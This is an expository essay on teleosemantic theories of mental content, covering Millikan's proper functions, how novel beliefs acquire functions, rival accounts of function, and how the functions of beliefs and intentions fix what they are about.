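# Beliefs and Intentions as Devices with Proper Functions, and Whether Artificial Systems Can Have Them

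## What does it mean to say that a belief has a job to do?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how a thought comes to be about something. A person who believes that it is raining is in a certain state, presumably a brain state, that concerns the weather. Philosophers call what she believes, that it is raining, the content of that state. Because it has this content, the belief is true if it is raining and false if it isn't. According to teleosemantic theories, a state has its content because of what the state, or the systems that make and use it, are for, in the sense in which a heart is for pumping blood. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who has argued since the 1980s that belief and related states are biological categories. If she is right, whether a frog, a vending machine or a language model has beliefs depends on how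 it came to be the way it is as well as on how it behaves now.

### Hearts, can openers and beliefs

A heart too diseased to pump blood is still a heart. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that it belongs with healthy hearts because it is for pumping blood, not because of what it does or is able to do. She thinks a great many ordinary categories work this way, including thermometers, can openers, kidneys and mating displays. A can opener that can't open a can is still a can opener. Resemblance isn't enough to put something in such a category, so a piece of driftwood that looks just like an oar is not an oar.

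Millikan argues that a broken device is a defective member of its kind, which is different from a borderline one. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book, but nobody thinks it is a defective book. Calling a thing defective holds it to a standard, and Millikan thinks that standard comes from the history of its kind. Very roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why things of that kind still exist.

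In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan (1993) hypothesizes that belief, desire, memory and perception are function categories in the biologist's sense, as broad as limb, hormone or eye. Millikan (1989) also holds that a conscious intention has a proper function that coincides with its content, so the function of the intention to shut the door is to get the door shut. On this view, a false belief has failed at its function but is still a belief, much as a heart that doesn't pump is still a heart.

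Millikan also makes a stronger claim, which she calls more contentious. She holds that narrower types, such as the belief that it is raining or the desire to visit Paris, are functional types as well. Natural selection can hardly have shaped a desire for Paris in particular, so her theory needs something more to explain how that desire can have a function. A specific belief also has no single result that it is always for. The belief that it is raining leads one person to find an umbrella and another to bring in the washing. Millikan argues that this belief differs from others in the condition the world has to meet if the belief is to help with whatever its owner is doing.

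### A fox taken for a cat

The comparison between beliefs and organs is limited, because hearts aren't about anything. Millikan's *Naturalizing Intentionality* starts from this difficulty. In the nineteenth century Franz Brentano revived the term "intentionality" for the aboutness of thought, which he took to separate the mental from everything else. Thoughts can stand in a relation to what does not exist. A false belief corresponds to no fact, and an unfulfilled intention aims at something that never happens. Millikan points out that biological purposes can also be for something that never happens. The stomach is for digesting food and the blink reflex is for keeping sand out of the eye, and either can fail. Yet no one would say that a stomach is about digestion, so aboutness must require something more than a purpose that can go unfulfilled.

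The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a case in which Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. Suppose we add that she then intends to bring the cat indoors. Her belief is a descriptive state, which is supposed to fit the world. It doesn't, because the animal is a fox, so the belief needs changing. Her intention is a directive state, which is supposed to change the world to fit the intention. If the animal disappears over the fence, the intention is unfulfilled but not false, so Joan has nothing in it to correct. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

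The two kinds of state can have the same content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, people can believe, hope, doubt or intend the same thing, so an account of belief has to explain the attitude as well as the content. Not every state belongs to only one kind. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, suggests that human intentions probably do both jobs at once, directing action and describing the person's own future so that she can plan around it. If Joan intends to bring the cat in, she may already be counting on having it in the house tonight.

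Her belief about the cat is a misrepresentation because its content does not match the world. Many philosophers consider the capacity to misrepresent essential to representation, but the most natural account of content does not allow for misrepresentation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the intuition behind that account, which is that smoke means fire and the rings in a tree stump represent the tree's age. Perhaps a mental state, too, simply means whatever causes it. In its crudest form, the causal theory is that a state R represents the presence of an F if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R.

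On this account, if Joan's R meant "there is a cat", only cats would ever cause it. But a small fox has just caused it, so R does not mean "there is a cat". The nearest content that fits the facts is "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true, so Joan seems to have made no mistake. If a bag of leaves fools her tomorrow, the content will include bags of leaves too, and she will be right again. Every apparent error becomes one more thing that the belief was about all along. Jerry Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another "or" to the content.

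Counting only the reliable causes doesn't help much, because errors can be reliable too. In bad light, small foxes at the far end of a garden may very reliably cause Joan to believe there is a cat there. Someone who never learned to tell rooks from crows mistakes rooks for crows every time.

Desires and intentions raise the same trouble from the other end. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation* the examples are a belief about an ice-cream, which a plastic ice-cream or a hologram could equally well cause, and desires, whose results always include some that nobody wanted. If Joan frightens the neighbour's hens while she chases the fox, a theory on which a desire is for whatever it brings about would make frightened hens part of what she was after. The remedy proposed there is to ask which of the many causes and effects belong to the purpose of the state. A desire is for the effect that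 it is the desire's biological purpose to produce, and a belief is about the condition that it is the belief's biological purpose to accompany. A fox may cause the cat-belief as often as it likes without the belief's being there for foxes. (How exactly to read the purpose off the history is something on which teleosemanticists disagree among themselves.)

The idea developed over about ten years. Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation" was among the first modern attempts to explain content by reliable causes. In a 1981 book, Fred Dretske developed a notion of information, or "indication", on which one state indicates another only if the other really obtains, so indication can never be false. Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* and David Papineau's own version of the theory both appeared in 1984. In 1986 Dretske added function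 to his theory, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Since things don't always perform their functions, a representation can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau also included learning as a source of functions, Dretske included conditioning, and Millikan included the selection of ideas that people copy from one another, so "biological" functions in this literature need not be innate.

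### Two senses of "function"

The view described here is easy to confuse with functionalism, an older doctrine in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. On a simple version, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes groaning. "Function" in this sense refers to what a state does, whereas a "proper function" is what a state is for.

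An example from Millikan's discussion of Robert Cummins shows the gap between causal role and proper function. Cummins analysed a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system around it. By that standard, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, since that is what they contribute to the water cycle. Millikan accepts that clouds function as rain producers but denies that they have a purpose, and it does seem right that a cloud that drifts off without raining has not malfunctioned. The diseased heart is the reverse case. Cummins is explicit that whatever functions as a pump must be able to pump, so a heart that no longer can has lost its causal role, but its proper function is unchanged.

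Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, suggest that biologists need both notions. Physiologists care how a part contributes to the whole, but when they talk about malfunction, or ask why an organ is there at all, they seem to have purposes in mind. Some philosophers, however, think biology can do without any such notion of malfunction, and others think that malfunctioning is just being statistically unusual. The contrast with functionalism is also less stark than the labels make it look, because functionalists often spoke of a state's *normal* causal role, sometimes specifically to allow for pathology. But "normal" then needs explaining, and Millikan argues that no one can explain it without bringing in the past.

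Causal role also leaves out what a belief is about. A functionalist can describe how the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru interacts with other beliefs and with desires, and what a person who has it will tend to do. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* objects that nothing in this description connects the belief to Lima. The words "that Lima is the capital of Peru" only label a position in a network of inner causes, and another label would do as well. Including Lima among the causes brings back the problem of the plastic ice-cream. It also isn't enough for a state to involve things outside the head, since being married and being solvent both do, and neither represents anything.

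A theory of this sort has to explain two things, and it can succeed at one and fail at the other. The first is what makes a state a representation at all, when stomachs and solvency are not. The second is why the state has the particular content it has, such as cat rather than cat-or-fox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the representational status question and the content-determination question, and notes that the debate has tended to focus on content. Joan's fox raises the second question, since everyone grants that her state represents something. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, separates the two questions and expects a single framework to explain both what it is to be a representation and what it is to be a heart or a kidney.

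### Failing without breaking a rule

When teleosemanticists say what a belief is "supposed" to do, they mean that it has a function it can fail to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, may fail to secrete melatonin, though secreting it is still the gland's function. Functions are norms only in this sense, so they don't imply anything about what anybody ought to do without a further premise. Joan's belief has failed to perform its function, but the theory doesn't settle whether she should have looked more carefully.

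A thing can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Millikan notes that the colouring of many small animals is for hiding them from predators, and that most of these animals get eaten anyway. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes the same point about sperm, which are for fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so. False beliefs could therefore be very common without casting doubt on the claim that belief-forming systems have the function of producing true ones.

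Millikan expects a good deal of failure. The heart works inside the body, where conditions are fairly steady. Systems that guide behaviour work partly through the outside world, which the animal controls much less well, and often "it is, as it were, the world that fails us". The comparison with the diseased heart is therefore a little misleading, since Joan's eyes and brain may be in perfect order and the light may be the only problem. A better comparison for her mistake might be a diver with healthy lungs and an empty tank.

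### What kind of claim this is

Teleosemanticists claim that beliefs are states with a certain kind of function. This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "real nature" theory. It concerns what beliefs are, whatever people may have in mind when they use the word. The claim resembles the claim that water is H2O, since people could recognise water long before anyone knew what it was made of. Teleosemanticists therefore accept that someone who says Joan thinks it's a cat does not have natural selection in mind, and could deny that evolution ever happened without misusing the word "thinks". Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, accordingly discusses the theory as a scientific reduction.

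Millikan uses the same comparison for "function" itself to answer an objection that several philosophers had raised. They argued that "function" cannot mean anything to do with natural selection, because William Harvey discovered what the heart is for some two centuries before Darwin. This is a good objection to an analysis of Harvey's concept, but it doesn't count against a theory of what he discovered, just as the Romans' ignorance of chemistry doesn't count against a chemical theory of the water they drank.

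Defining beliefs by the job they have to do also changes how behaviour bears on whether something has them. On the main rival approach, dispositionalism, to believe something is, more or less, to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines and field goals while knowing nothing about his insides. Millikan would count his behaviour as very good evidence that he has beliefs, but not as what having them consists in, just as litmus paper turning red is evidence of acidity but not what acidity is.

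One weakness of this approach is that teleosemanticists have no experiment comparable to taking water apart and showing what is in it. Millikan concedes that she can ultimately defend her definition only with a series of examples showing that it is useful in building explanations. Such evidence is slower to gather and easier to dispute. Critics also suspect that the analogy with water makes it too easy to dismiss awkward imaginary cases, above all the case of a being with no history that is a perfect physical copy of a person. Investigating the real nature of something can also reveal that one name covers two kinds, as it did with jade, which proved to be two chemically distinct minerals. Millikan admits that nothing guaranteed in advance that the things people call functions would form a single kind, though she thinks they do to a surprising extent. There is likewise no guarantee that beliefs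 form a single kind.

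## What is a proper function, and how can a new belief have one?

Hearts could have functions that depend on what earlier hearts did, but it is harder to see how a belief could have such a function if nobody has ever held it before. Whether teleosemantics can handle new beliefs depends on its exact definition of a proper function.

### Neander's definition

The philosopher Karen Neander (1991) defined proper functions for the parts of organisms. In paraphrase, a part X of an organism O has the proper function of doing whatever earlier items of X's type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind X. (Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effect on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own reproduction.)

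In this definition, "whatever earlier items did" places the function in the past, so what Joan's heart does today makes no difference to what it is for. The fitness condition excludes the thumping noise, which hearts have always made without benefiting their owners. The causal condition is stricter because it also excludes benefits that don't explain why a trait spread. For example, some biologists think zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Stripes also entertain safari guests, as Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* points out. That may benefit zebras today, but it isn't why they have stripes.

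The definition leaves open how far back in a trait's history to look. Natural selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. After every member of a species has a trait, selection usually continues to maintain it by removing harmful mutations. If no such mutations occur for a while, there are no variants to select between. One proposal is that the trait then keeps its function as long as it remains useful.

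According to Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the French philosopher Goblot was already arguing at the start of the twentieth century that functions are selected effects. He counted intelligent design as a kind of selection alongside natural selection. Neander's definition is narrower. It applies only to what genes pass on, so it excludes words, customs and can openers, which have no genotype.

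### Copies, rare performances and lucky accidents

On Millikan's definition, which does not mention genes, an item can acquire a proper function by being a reproduction of earlier items, such as a copy or a copy of a copy. The earlier items must have performed the function, partly because of properties the copy shares with them, and the copy must exist because they performed it. An item can also acquire a function by being the product of something that already has one, and this second route matters most for beliefs.

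It is hard to say exactly what counts as a copy. *Learning and Selection* (Kingsbury 2008) proposes some minimum conditions. The copy must share properties with the original, the original must cause the copy to exist, and the copy would have lacked some of those properties if the original had lacked them. Kingsbury concedes that these conditions aren't sufficient, since the food someone ate last week may have given them the energy to find similar food this week, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's. Hearts are also an awkward case, because a mother's heart doesn't directly produce her daughter's. Yet hearts have to count as a lineage, because they are the standard example of things with proper functions.

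On either definition, an item can have a function that things of its type very rarely perform. For example, human babies are rumoured to hibernate instantly when submerged in very cold water. Millikan points out that this ability could have saved only a few lives. It has a function if it saved enough lives to establish the relevant genes, but not if it is only a by-product of something else.

A broken arm still has its function because of its history. A Bible in a soldier's breast pocket may save his life by stopping a bullet, but stopping bullets is not its function, because this useful accident has no such history behind it.

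### The first person to taste a jaffa

Kingsbury's example of a novel belief is "This is a jaffa", where a jaffa is a kind of sweet. Natural selection may explain why people form an alarming belief when a dog growls nearby, since those who didn't were more likely to be eaten. But nobody's ancestors left more children because they could recognise jaffas. Suppose Joan is the first person to be given one. Her belief has no ancestors, so on Neander's definition it has no function, and if content depends on functions, it seems the belief can't be about anything.

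Critics have raised versions of this objection since the early days of teleosemantics, using examples such as democracy, microwave ovens and celebrities. The problem also applies to most beliefs about particular people and places, which would have meant nothing to our remote ancestors. A theory that couldn't explain these beliefs would leave out most of human thought.

Millikan's answer starts with the example of a photocopier. A photocopier has what Millikan calls a relational function, which is to produce something that matches whatever is in its feeder. When Joan puts in her tax return, the machine acquires the function of producing that particular pattern, even though nobody designed it to copy her return specifically and perhaps no photocopier has ever had to produce that pattern before. This more specific function is called an adapted function, and it comes from the relational function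 together with the page in the feeder.

Natural selection can produce relational functions too. Ducklings have a mechanism that imprints on them what their mother looks like. Because every mother looks different, selection favoured storing the appearance of whichever duck was the duckling's mother, and could not have favoured storing any particular appearance. In a duckling whose mother is Sabatha, the mechanism therefore has the adapted function of storing what Sabatha looks like. The function of the resulting memory is to enable the duckling to recognise Sabatha. If the duckling has no elder siblings, perhaps nothing has had that function before.

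The memory has a derived proper function, which depends on the mechanism that produced the memory, not on earlier memories of Sabatha. Roloff sets out the rule in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Suppose a mechanism has the function F1 of producing an item and a further function F2, which it performs by first performing F1. The item then has F2 as a derived function, provided the mechanism produced it in roughly the way such mechanisms perform F1 when all goes well. In the duckling, F1 is storing Sabatha's appearance and F2 is getting the duckling to recognise her.

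An item inherits only those functions of its producer that come after making the item in the same chain. A duck's feathers keep it warm and keep it afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other. If a mechanism had two unconnected functions like these, an item it made in performing one would not inherit the other.

Joan's case involves two mechanisms. Roloff thinks it plausible that people have a mechanism whose relational function is to produce a concept of whatever they have just come across. When Joan comes across a jaffa, the mechanism acquires the adapted function of producing a concept of jaffas, and the concept has the derived function of collecting and storing information about them.

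People also have mechanisms that form beliefs. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, explains that their function is to produce beliefs that stand in the right relation to the world, so that the beliefs can help to satisfy desires and lead to further beliefs. When Joan has a jaffa in her mouth, such a mechanism has the adapted function of producing the belief that this is a jaffa. The belief inherits the mechanism's functions that come after its production, so it is supposed to contribute to inferences that get Joan what she wants, for example by leading her to ask for another jaffa by name. A new belief can therefore have a function because of the long history of the mechanisms that produced it.

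This explains how a new belief can have a function, but not why the mechanism is supposed to produce this particular belief when a jaffa is present. To explain that, Millikan needs a systematic mapping between beliefs and states of affairs.

The word "roughly" in Roloff's rule allows for false beliefs. Suppose that Joan later bites into an imitation and takes it for a jaffa. Her belief-forming mechanism has not worked in what Millikan calls the Normal way, the way such mechanisms worked on the past occasions that explain their selection. If a belief could have its function only when a mechanism produced it in exactly that way, every belief would be true. Millikan therefore requires only that the way a mechanism produces an item approximate the Normal way "in some undefined degree". This makes the boundary of what counts as a belief vague. Millikan accepts borderline cases, which arise when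 the producer itself partly fails. A delirious patient's jumbled thoughts might be one.

Some critics see derived functions as an ad hoc fix. In work that Roloff quotes, Garson calls the approach cumbersome, and Capraru complains that it leaves Millikan with two different things called functions. Roloff replies that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions of relational ones. Saying that the photocopier is supposed to print Joan's tax return just means that it is supposed to copy what is in the feeder, and that her tax return is in the feeder. This reply seems right, because anyone who accepts that selection can favour a mechanism for matching things has already accepted everything that the terms "adapted" and "derived" describe.

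Garson has a more serious worry about the range of derived functions. Honeybees dance to tell one another where to find nectar, and a bee can indicate a place that no bee has indicated before by varying the angle or speed of its dance. But no variation will produce a dance about communism, and Garson suspects that derived functions are limited in the same way. Roloff replies that the bees are limited because the relational function of their dancing is so narrow, whereas human concept formation can take almost anything as its object. A mechanism with a broad enough relational function would solve the problem, but this reply doesn't show that humans have one. Selection might have favoured forming concepts of whatever humans encountered, or only of certain useful kinds of thing. Which it favoured is a question for psychology.

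Derived functions also always need a producer that has a function already. The first appearance of a mutation has none, and neither does anything that the mutated part goes on to produce. (A creature assembled by chance would have no functions at all.)

### Can learning confer functions directly?

Papineau has a simpler answer to the problem of new beliefs. He thinks learning is itself a selection process, so a learned belief can acquire its own function without inheriting one. His model is learning by trial and error. A pigeon in a box scratches the floor, pecks at various things and eventually pecks a button that releases food. It then pecks the button more and more often because pecking there has brought it food. In much the same way, we explain why animals have hearts by saying what hearts have done for them.

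Cultural copying is another candidate, and what gets copied is clearer here. A greeting ritual may persist because people copy it from one another and because it has made past meetings go more smoothly. On Millikan's definition, the ritual then has a function directly, even though no gene is responsible for it.

Kingsbury argues that learning in general does not fit this pattern. She adapts an account by David Hull and colleagues on which selection involves repeated rounds of copying. The copies vary, and their interactions with the environment affect how often they are copied. Sorting without copying is not enough for selection. For example, waves wear soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so hard rocks stay on the beach longer, but their hardness isn't *for* anything because rocks have no descendants.

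The pigeon may well pass this test, if each peck counts as a copy of an earlier one. Kingsbury then imagines spending five years learning to grow tomatoes by trying different varieties and soil treatments. The gardener abandons hypotheses that fail and develops modified versions of promising ones. This looks like selection, except that the hypothesis that finally becomes a belief has no modified versions, so it succeeds by surviving rather than reproducing. Kingsbury allows that the example might still work if what reproduces is each planting, or each time the gardener recalls the hypothesis, but making the case fit takes a good deal of effort.

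Many ordinary beliefs are far from fitting this account. Someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France may never have considered the alternatives. The reader remembers the information and forgets the typeface, but the typeface was never a rival belief. Kingsbury is also unconvinced by Papineau's one human example, in which adults' approval teaches a child to call blue things "blue". Infants can sort colours long before they speak, and children learn their first language's vocabulary without needing such feedback.

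Kingsbury argues that even if selection works on concepts, beliefs don't get proper functions from the concepts that make them up, because the functions of parts don't add up to a function for the whole. Suppose that parts from several old devices accidentally come together into something that opens cans. The blade is for cutting and the handle is for turning a cog, but the whole thing isn't for opening cans. Selected concepts might still give beliefs their content, but for their proper functions Kingsbury points to Millikan's derived functions as the alternative.

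Garson drops the copying requirement. He says a theory of functions should distinguish a function from a lucky accident, let a function explain why a trait is there, and let a thing have a function it can't perform. A theory based on selection through reproduction does all this, but he thinks one based on selection through retention does it equally well. A trait can acquire a function if it persists within a population because of what it does, while its rivals disappear.

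His main example is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. Most neurons in one layer of a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. If an experimenter covers one eye from birth, then within a few months most of them respond only to the other eye, and they continue to do so after the patch comes off. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes keep the usual proportion of neurons that respond to both. It seems that the active synapses drive out the inactive ones. On Garson's view, the surviving synapses acquire the function of carrying visual information, because that is why they survived. Mere strengthening is not enough. If two neurons become better connected because they are often active together, but nothing competes with that connection, he thinks no new function arises. (The same distinction bears on the training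 of artificial neural networks.)

The rocks on the beach are an obvious difficulty for Garson. He replies that they don't form a population, since one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. To deal with rocks that lie in a pile and grind one another down, he measures what proportion of the possible pairs in a group affect each other. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives a score of 0.4. He suggests that a group might have to score well above 0.5 to count as a population, but admits that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Synapses competing for a single muscle fibre score much higher, because the success of one means the failure of all the others.

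The score on this measure depends heavily on which group one chooses. Garson estimates a score of about 0.08 for a whole region of the hippocampus, well below that of the pile of rocks, and replies that the region is not the relevant population. But any three rocks in the pile that all touch one another would score 1, the maximum, so he needs a reason beyond the measure itself not to count them as a population.

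Retention helps with the tomato hypothesis, which outlasted its competitors, but not with the belief about Paris, which had none. So we still need derived functions for much of what people learn from others.

The two approaches may also differ on addiction. Garson and Papineau have argued that drugs such as nicotine hijack the brain's system for learning from rewards. The drug releases dopamine without the usual reward, which strengthens the neural structures that led the person to take it. On their view, those structures acquire the function of making the person seek the drug, and derived functions can't account for this because the learning system isn't working Normally. Roloff replies that the structures can still have derived functions because they arise in approximately the Normal way, as false beliefs do.

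### Can a theory of functions do without history?

Some philosophers try to define functions without appealing to past selection. They then have to explain malfunction.

On Cummins's account, a heart that can't pump has lost its function. Cummins discusses Carl Hempel's question of why circulating the blood is the function of the heartbeat when making heart sounds is not. Hempel answered that only circulation secures something necessary for the "proper working" of the organism. On Cummins's account, the function depends on which capacity of the larger system one wants to explain, so making sounds would be the function in an explanation of what a doctor hears through a stethoscope.

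Millikan objects to equating malfunction with being statistically unusual, because typical members of a kind may fail too. Most mating displays, for instance, may well fail to attract a mate. Appealing to what a thing would do in the conditions usual for its kind doesn't work either. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the usual conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where the remaining mouse would be disposed mainly to explode. Millikan concludes that the relevant conditions must be those in which mice's dispositions helped them survive in the past. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that even explanations of how bodies and brains operate, which many think Cummins's account covers, use a notion of normal function that isn't his.

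On Bence Nanay's modal theory, roughly, a trait has a function if, in some relatively similar possible situations, it performs that function and thereby contributes to the organism's fitness. A heart stopped by a clot still has the function of pumping, because it would be pumping without the clot. The theory's implications are less clear for a heart so malformed from the beginning that it could have pumped only if it had developed very differently. In *Function attribution depends on the explanatory context* (2012), Nanay holds that the functions we attribute depend partly on what we are trying to explain. If this context also determines which possible situations are similar enough, then whether the malformed heart is malfunctioning would seem to depend on the investigator's interests.

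However, Nanay has a good reason for wanting a new theory, because he thinks historical definitions are circular. To apply Neander's definition, one has to know which earlier items are of the same type as X. But if hearts are defined by their function, one can't identify the earlier hearts without already knowing what hearts are for. Millikan's emphasis on copying offers a way to avoid this circularity, since one can trace an organ's descent before knowing its function. How well this works depends on the account of copying, which Kingsbury's discussion shows is unfinished. *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory* (Leahy and Huber, 2017) answers another objection to the historical view by explaining how traits lose their functions.

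In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini instead define functions as stable causal contributions to the objective goals of organisms in a population, chiefly survival and inclusive fitness. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, earlier goal-based theories had trouble with malfunction because they considered what each individual trait contributed, and a broken heart contributes nothing. Maley and Piccinini consider what a type of trait regularly contributes, so a broken heart is defective because it fails to do what hearts in the population regularly do. In *Function Drives Structural Development*, Piccinini also restricts the comparison to a suitable class within the population, presumably so that newborns don't count as defective for having no teeth.

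Of these rivals, the goal-based theory deals best with malfunction, and it may not need history to do it. But it has more difficulty separating functions from accidental benefits. Noses regularly hold up glasses, and glasses help short-sighted people see oncoming traffic, so holding up glasses looks like a stable contribution to survival. Neander's definition easily excludes this as a function, because noses were not selected for holding up glasses.

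## What are the jobs of beliefs and intentions, and how do they fix what these states are about?

A stomach has a proper function but isn't about anything, so having a proper function isn't enough to make a state about something. Millikan proposes that one system makes a representation and another uses it, and that the history of their cooperation determines what the representation is about. Other teleosemanticists agree that content depends on functions but disagree about which functions matter, and they give different answers even about what a frog's mental states represent.

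### A splash in the water

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Millikan, calls the beaver that splashes the producer of the signal and the beavers that dive its consumers. Natural selection or learning must have fitted the two to work together. Slapping would be useless if no other beaver responded, and diving would be useless if splashes were unrelated to danger. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as a visual system that sends signals and a motor system that acts on them.

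Each splash belongs to a set of related signals in which the time and place of the splash correspond to the time and place of danger. A splash by the dam at noon, for example, signals danger by the dam at noon. Millikan calls this pattern a mapping rule, because it pairs every possible signal in the set with a possible state of the world. The honeybee's dance has a richer rule, in which the direction and length of one part of the dance also correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. Millikan thinks a purpose is represented only when the state that represents it has alternatives that would have represented other purposes. A stomach has the purpose of digesting food but doesn't represent that purpose, because its other possible states don't stand for other purposes.

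Countless rules would pair splashes with states of the world, so Millikan needs a reason to prefer one. She looks at the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive and so helped keep the habit going, and asks which correspondence between splashes and the world explains how diving helped. She calls the conditions that such an explanation must mention Normal conditions, with a capital N because they need not be usual.

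The cases that make a behavior beneficial can be a small minority. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one season a beaver hears 100 splashes, 10 made in response to a predator and 90 in response to falling branches and other harmless things. Each dive loses the beaver one unit of feeding time, and failing to dive when there is a predator does harm equal to 200 units. If diving always works, a beaver that dives every time loses 100 units, and one that ignores every splash loses 10 × 200 = 2,000. The beaver that dives is 1,900 units better off, and the whole advantage comes from the ten real dangers, since each of the other 90 dives only wasted a unit of feeding time.

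On Millikan's theory the splash therefore means danger, although nine splashes in ten are false alarms. If the most frequent cause fixed the content, the splash would mean something like "falling branch". If every cause counted, the disjunction problem would return and the splash would mean "danger or falling branch". That condition did hold on the ten occasions when diving helped, but the part about branches doesn't explain why it helped. If *p* is the proportion of splashes that are genuine, *L* the loss from a missed danger and *c* the loss from a dive, diving is beneficial on average when *pL* is greater than *c*. With the numbers above, this holds when more than one splash in 200 is genuine, so selection could maintain a far less reliable signal than this one.

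Papineau makes the same point with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call. Even if clouds and aeroplanes were to set off most eagle calls, the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up at a cloud doesn't benefit a monkey.

### Conditions for beliefs, results for intentions

A beaver does much the same thing whenever it hears a splash, but a belief can serve different purposes. In Millikan's example, Joan believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. She might use this belief to keep dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed. If there is no umbrella in the closet, either use can succeed only by luck. Millikan takes the condition that both uses depend on, that there is an umbrella in the closet, to be the belief's content. The belief's consumers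 are the systems that need this condition to hold. In a person, these are the systems that draw inferences and make decisions.

Kingsbury rejects several simpler versions of this idea. One is that a belief has the function of being present when, and only when, a certain state of affairs obtains. But functions are effects, and varying along with something isn't an effect. Another version takes a belief's content to be whatever is necessary for the belief to help satisfy desires. Suppose Joan wrongly expects rain and takes an umbrella, which then shields her from a burst water pipe. Her belief helped her stay dry although it was false, so its truth wasn't necessary. Truth isn't sufficient either, since someone tied to a railway track can have only true beliefs about the approaching train and still be unable to escape. A Normal condition, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for success,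 is part of the explanation of how beliefs have usually helped when they did help, and burst pipes are not part of that explanation.

An intention is supposed to produce the same result each time it is used, even when conditions differ. Joan can carry out her intention to shut the door by pushing it, by moving a chair out of the way first or by asking someone who is nearer. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes a corresponding division of labour between the producer and consumer of a representation. The producer of a descriptive representation has to make it match the world so that the consumer can do its own task, whereas the consumer of a directive representation has to make the world match it. Millikan compares desires to blueprints, which show builders what to build.

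Jerry Fodor suspected that this account of desire was circular. He asked how Millikan could know that the desire to be rich has the function of making people rich without first looking at what it is a desire for. Kingsbury replies that a desire gets its function from its history, and that looking at what someone wants is only our easiest way of finding out what the function is. We face a similar difficulty with organs, whose evolutionary past we mostly infer from what they do now. This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it also means that confident claims about the function of a particular desire often rest on the content that the function is supposed to explain.

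### Beliefs that help by being false

On any theory of this kind, true beliefs are the ones that work as they should. Papineau argues that a false belief can still lead to success by luck, without doing its job. In his example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. Papineau says the belief's job was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, which it failed to do even though the monkey found water. An insect would be lucky in much the same way if its camouflage delighted a child whose laughter scared off a bird.

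Beliefs that regularly help when they are false are harder to deal with. Papineau considers the suggestion that most healthy people overestimate their social standing, and that those who judge it accurately tend to be depressed. If the flattering beliefs evolved because they made people more enterprising, they would perform a function precisely when they were false. Papineau answers that a belief can have two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and keeping cool. The function that fixes content is to guide action towards whatever the person wants. If someone enters a popularity contest to win $100, an inflated view of her popularity may encourage her to enter, but it won't help her win the money.

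Kingsbury discusses the claim that women who have given birth remember the pain as milder than it was. If this encourages them to have more children, selection might favour the false memory. But the memory would have the same effect however painful childbirth really was, so its falsity does not help explain the effect. The memory takes its content from the mapping rule for the whole system of beliefs, including other beliefs about childbirth and about pain. Kingsbury thinks the theory would face a serious problem only if some mechanism produced false beliefs because they were false, without relying on other mechanisms that produce true beliefs because they are true. Papineau's reply is slightly different, since he is willing to grant that a few beliefs do one of their jobs because they are false.

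### Settling what to do

Joan can want to spend August at home and also want to spend it at sea, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intending involves a commitment that desiring lacks. A desire is only one influence on what Joan will do, while an intention settles the matter unless something makes her reconsider. An intention also leaves her with further things to work out, such as which ferry to take, and rules out conflicting plans.

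Both states are directive on Millikan's account, but she suggests that an intention also describes the person's future, which helps to tell them apart. She argues that evolving a second representation of that settled future would have wasted space, since the one that directs action could serve both purposes. A hen's food call is also both descriptive and directive, but its two contents differ. The first is that there is food here, and the second is that the chicks are to come and eat it. In an intention the two contents are the same, since what Joan is to do is also what she is going to do.

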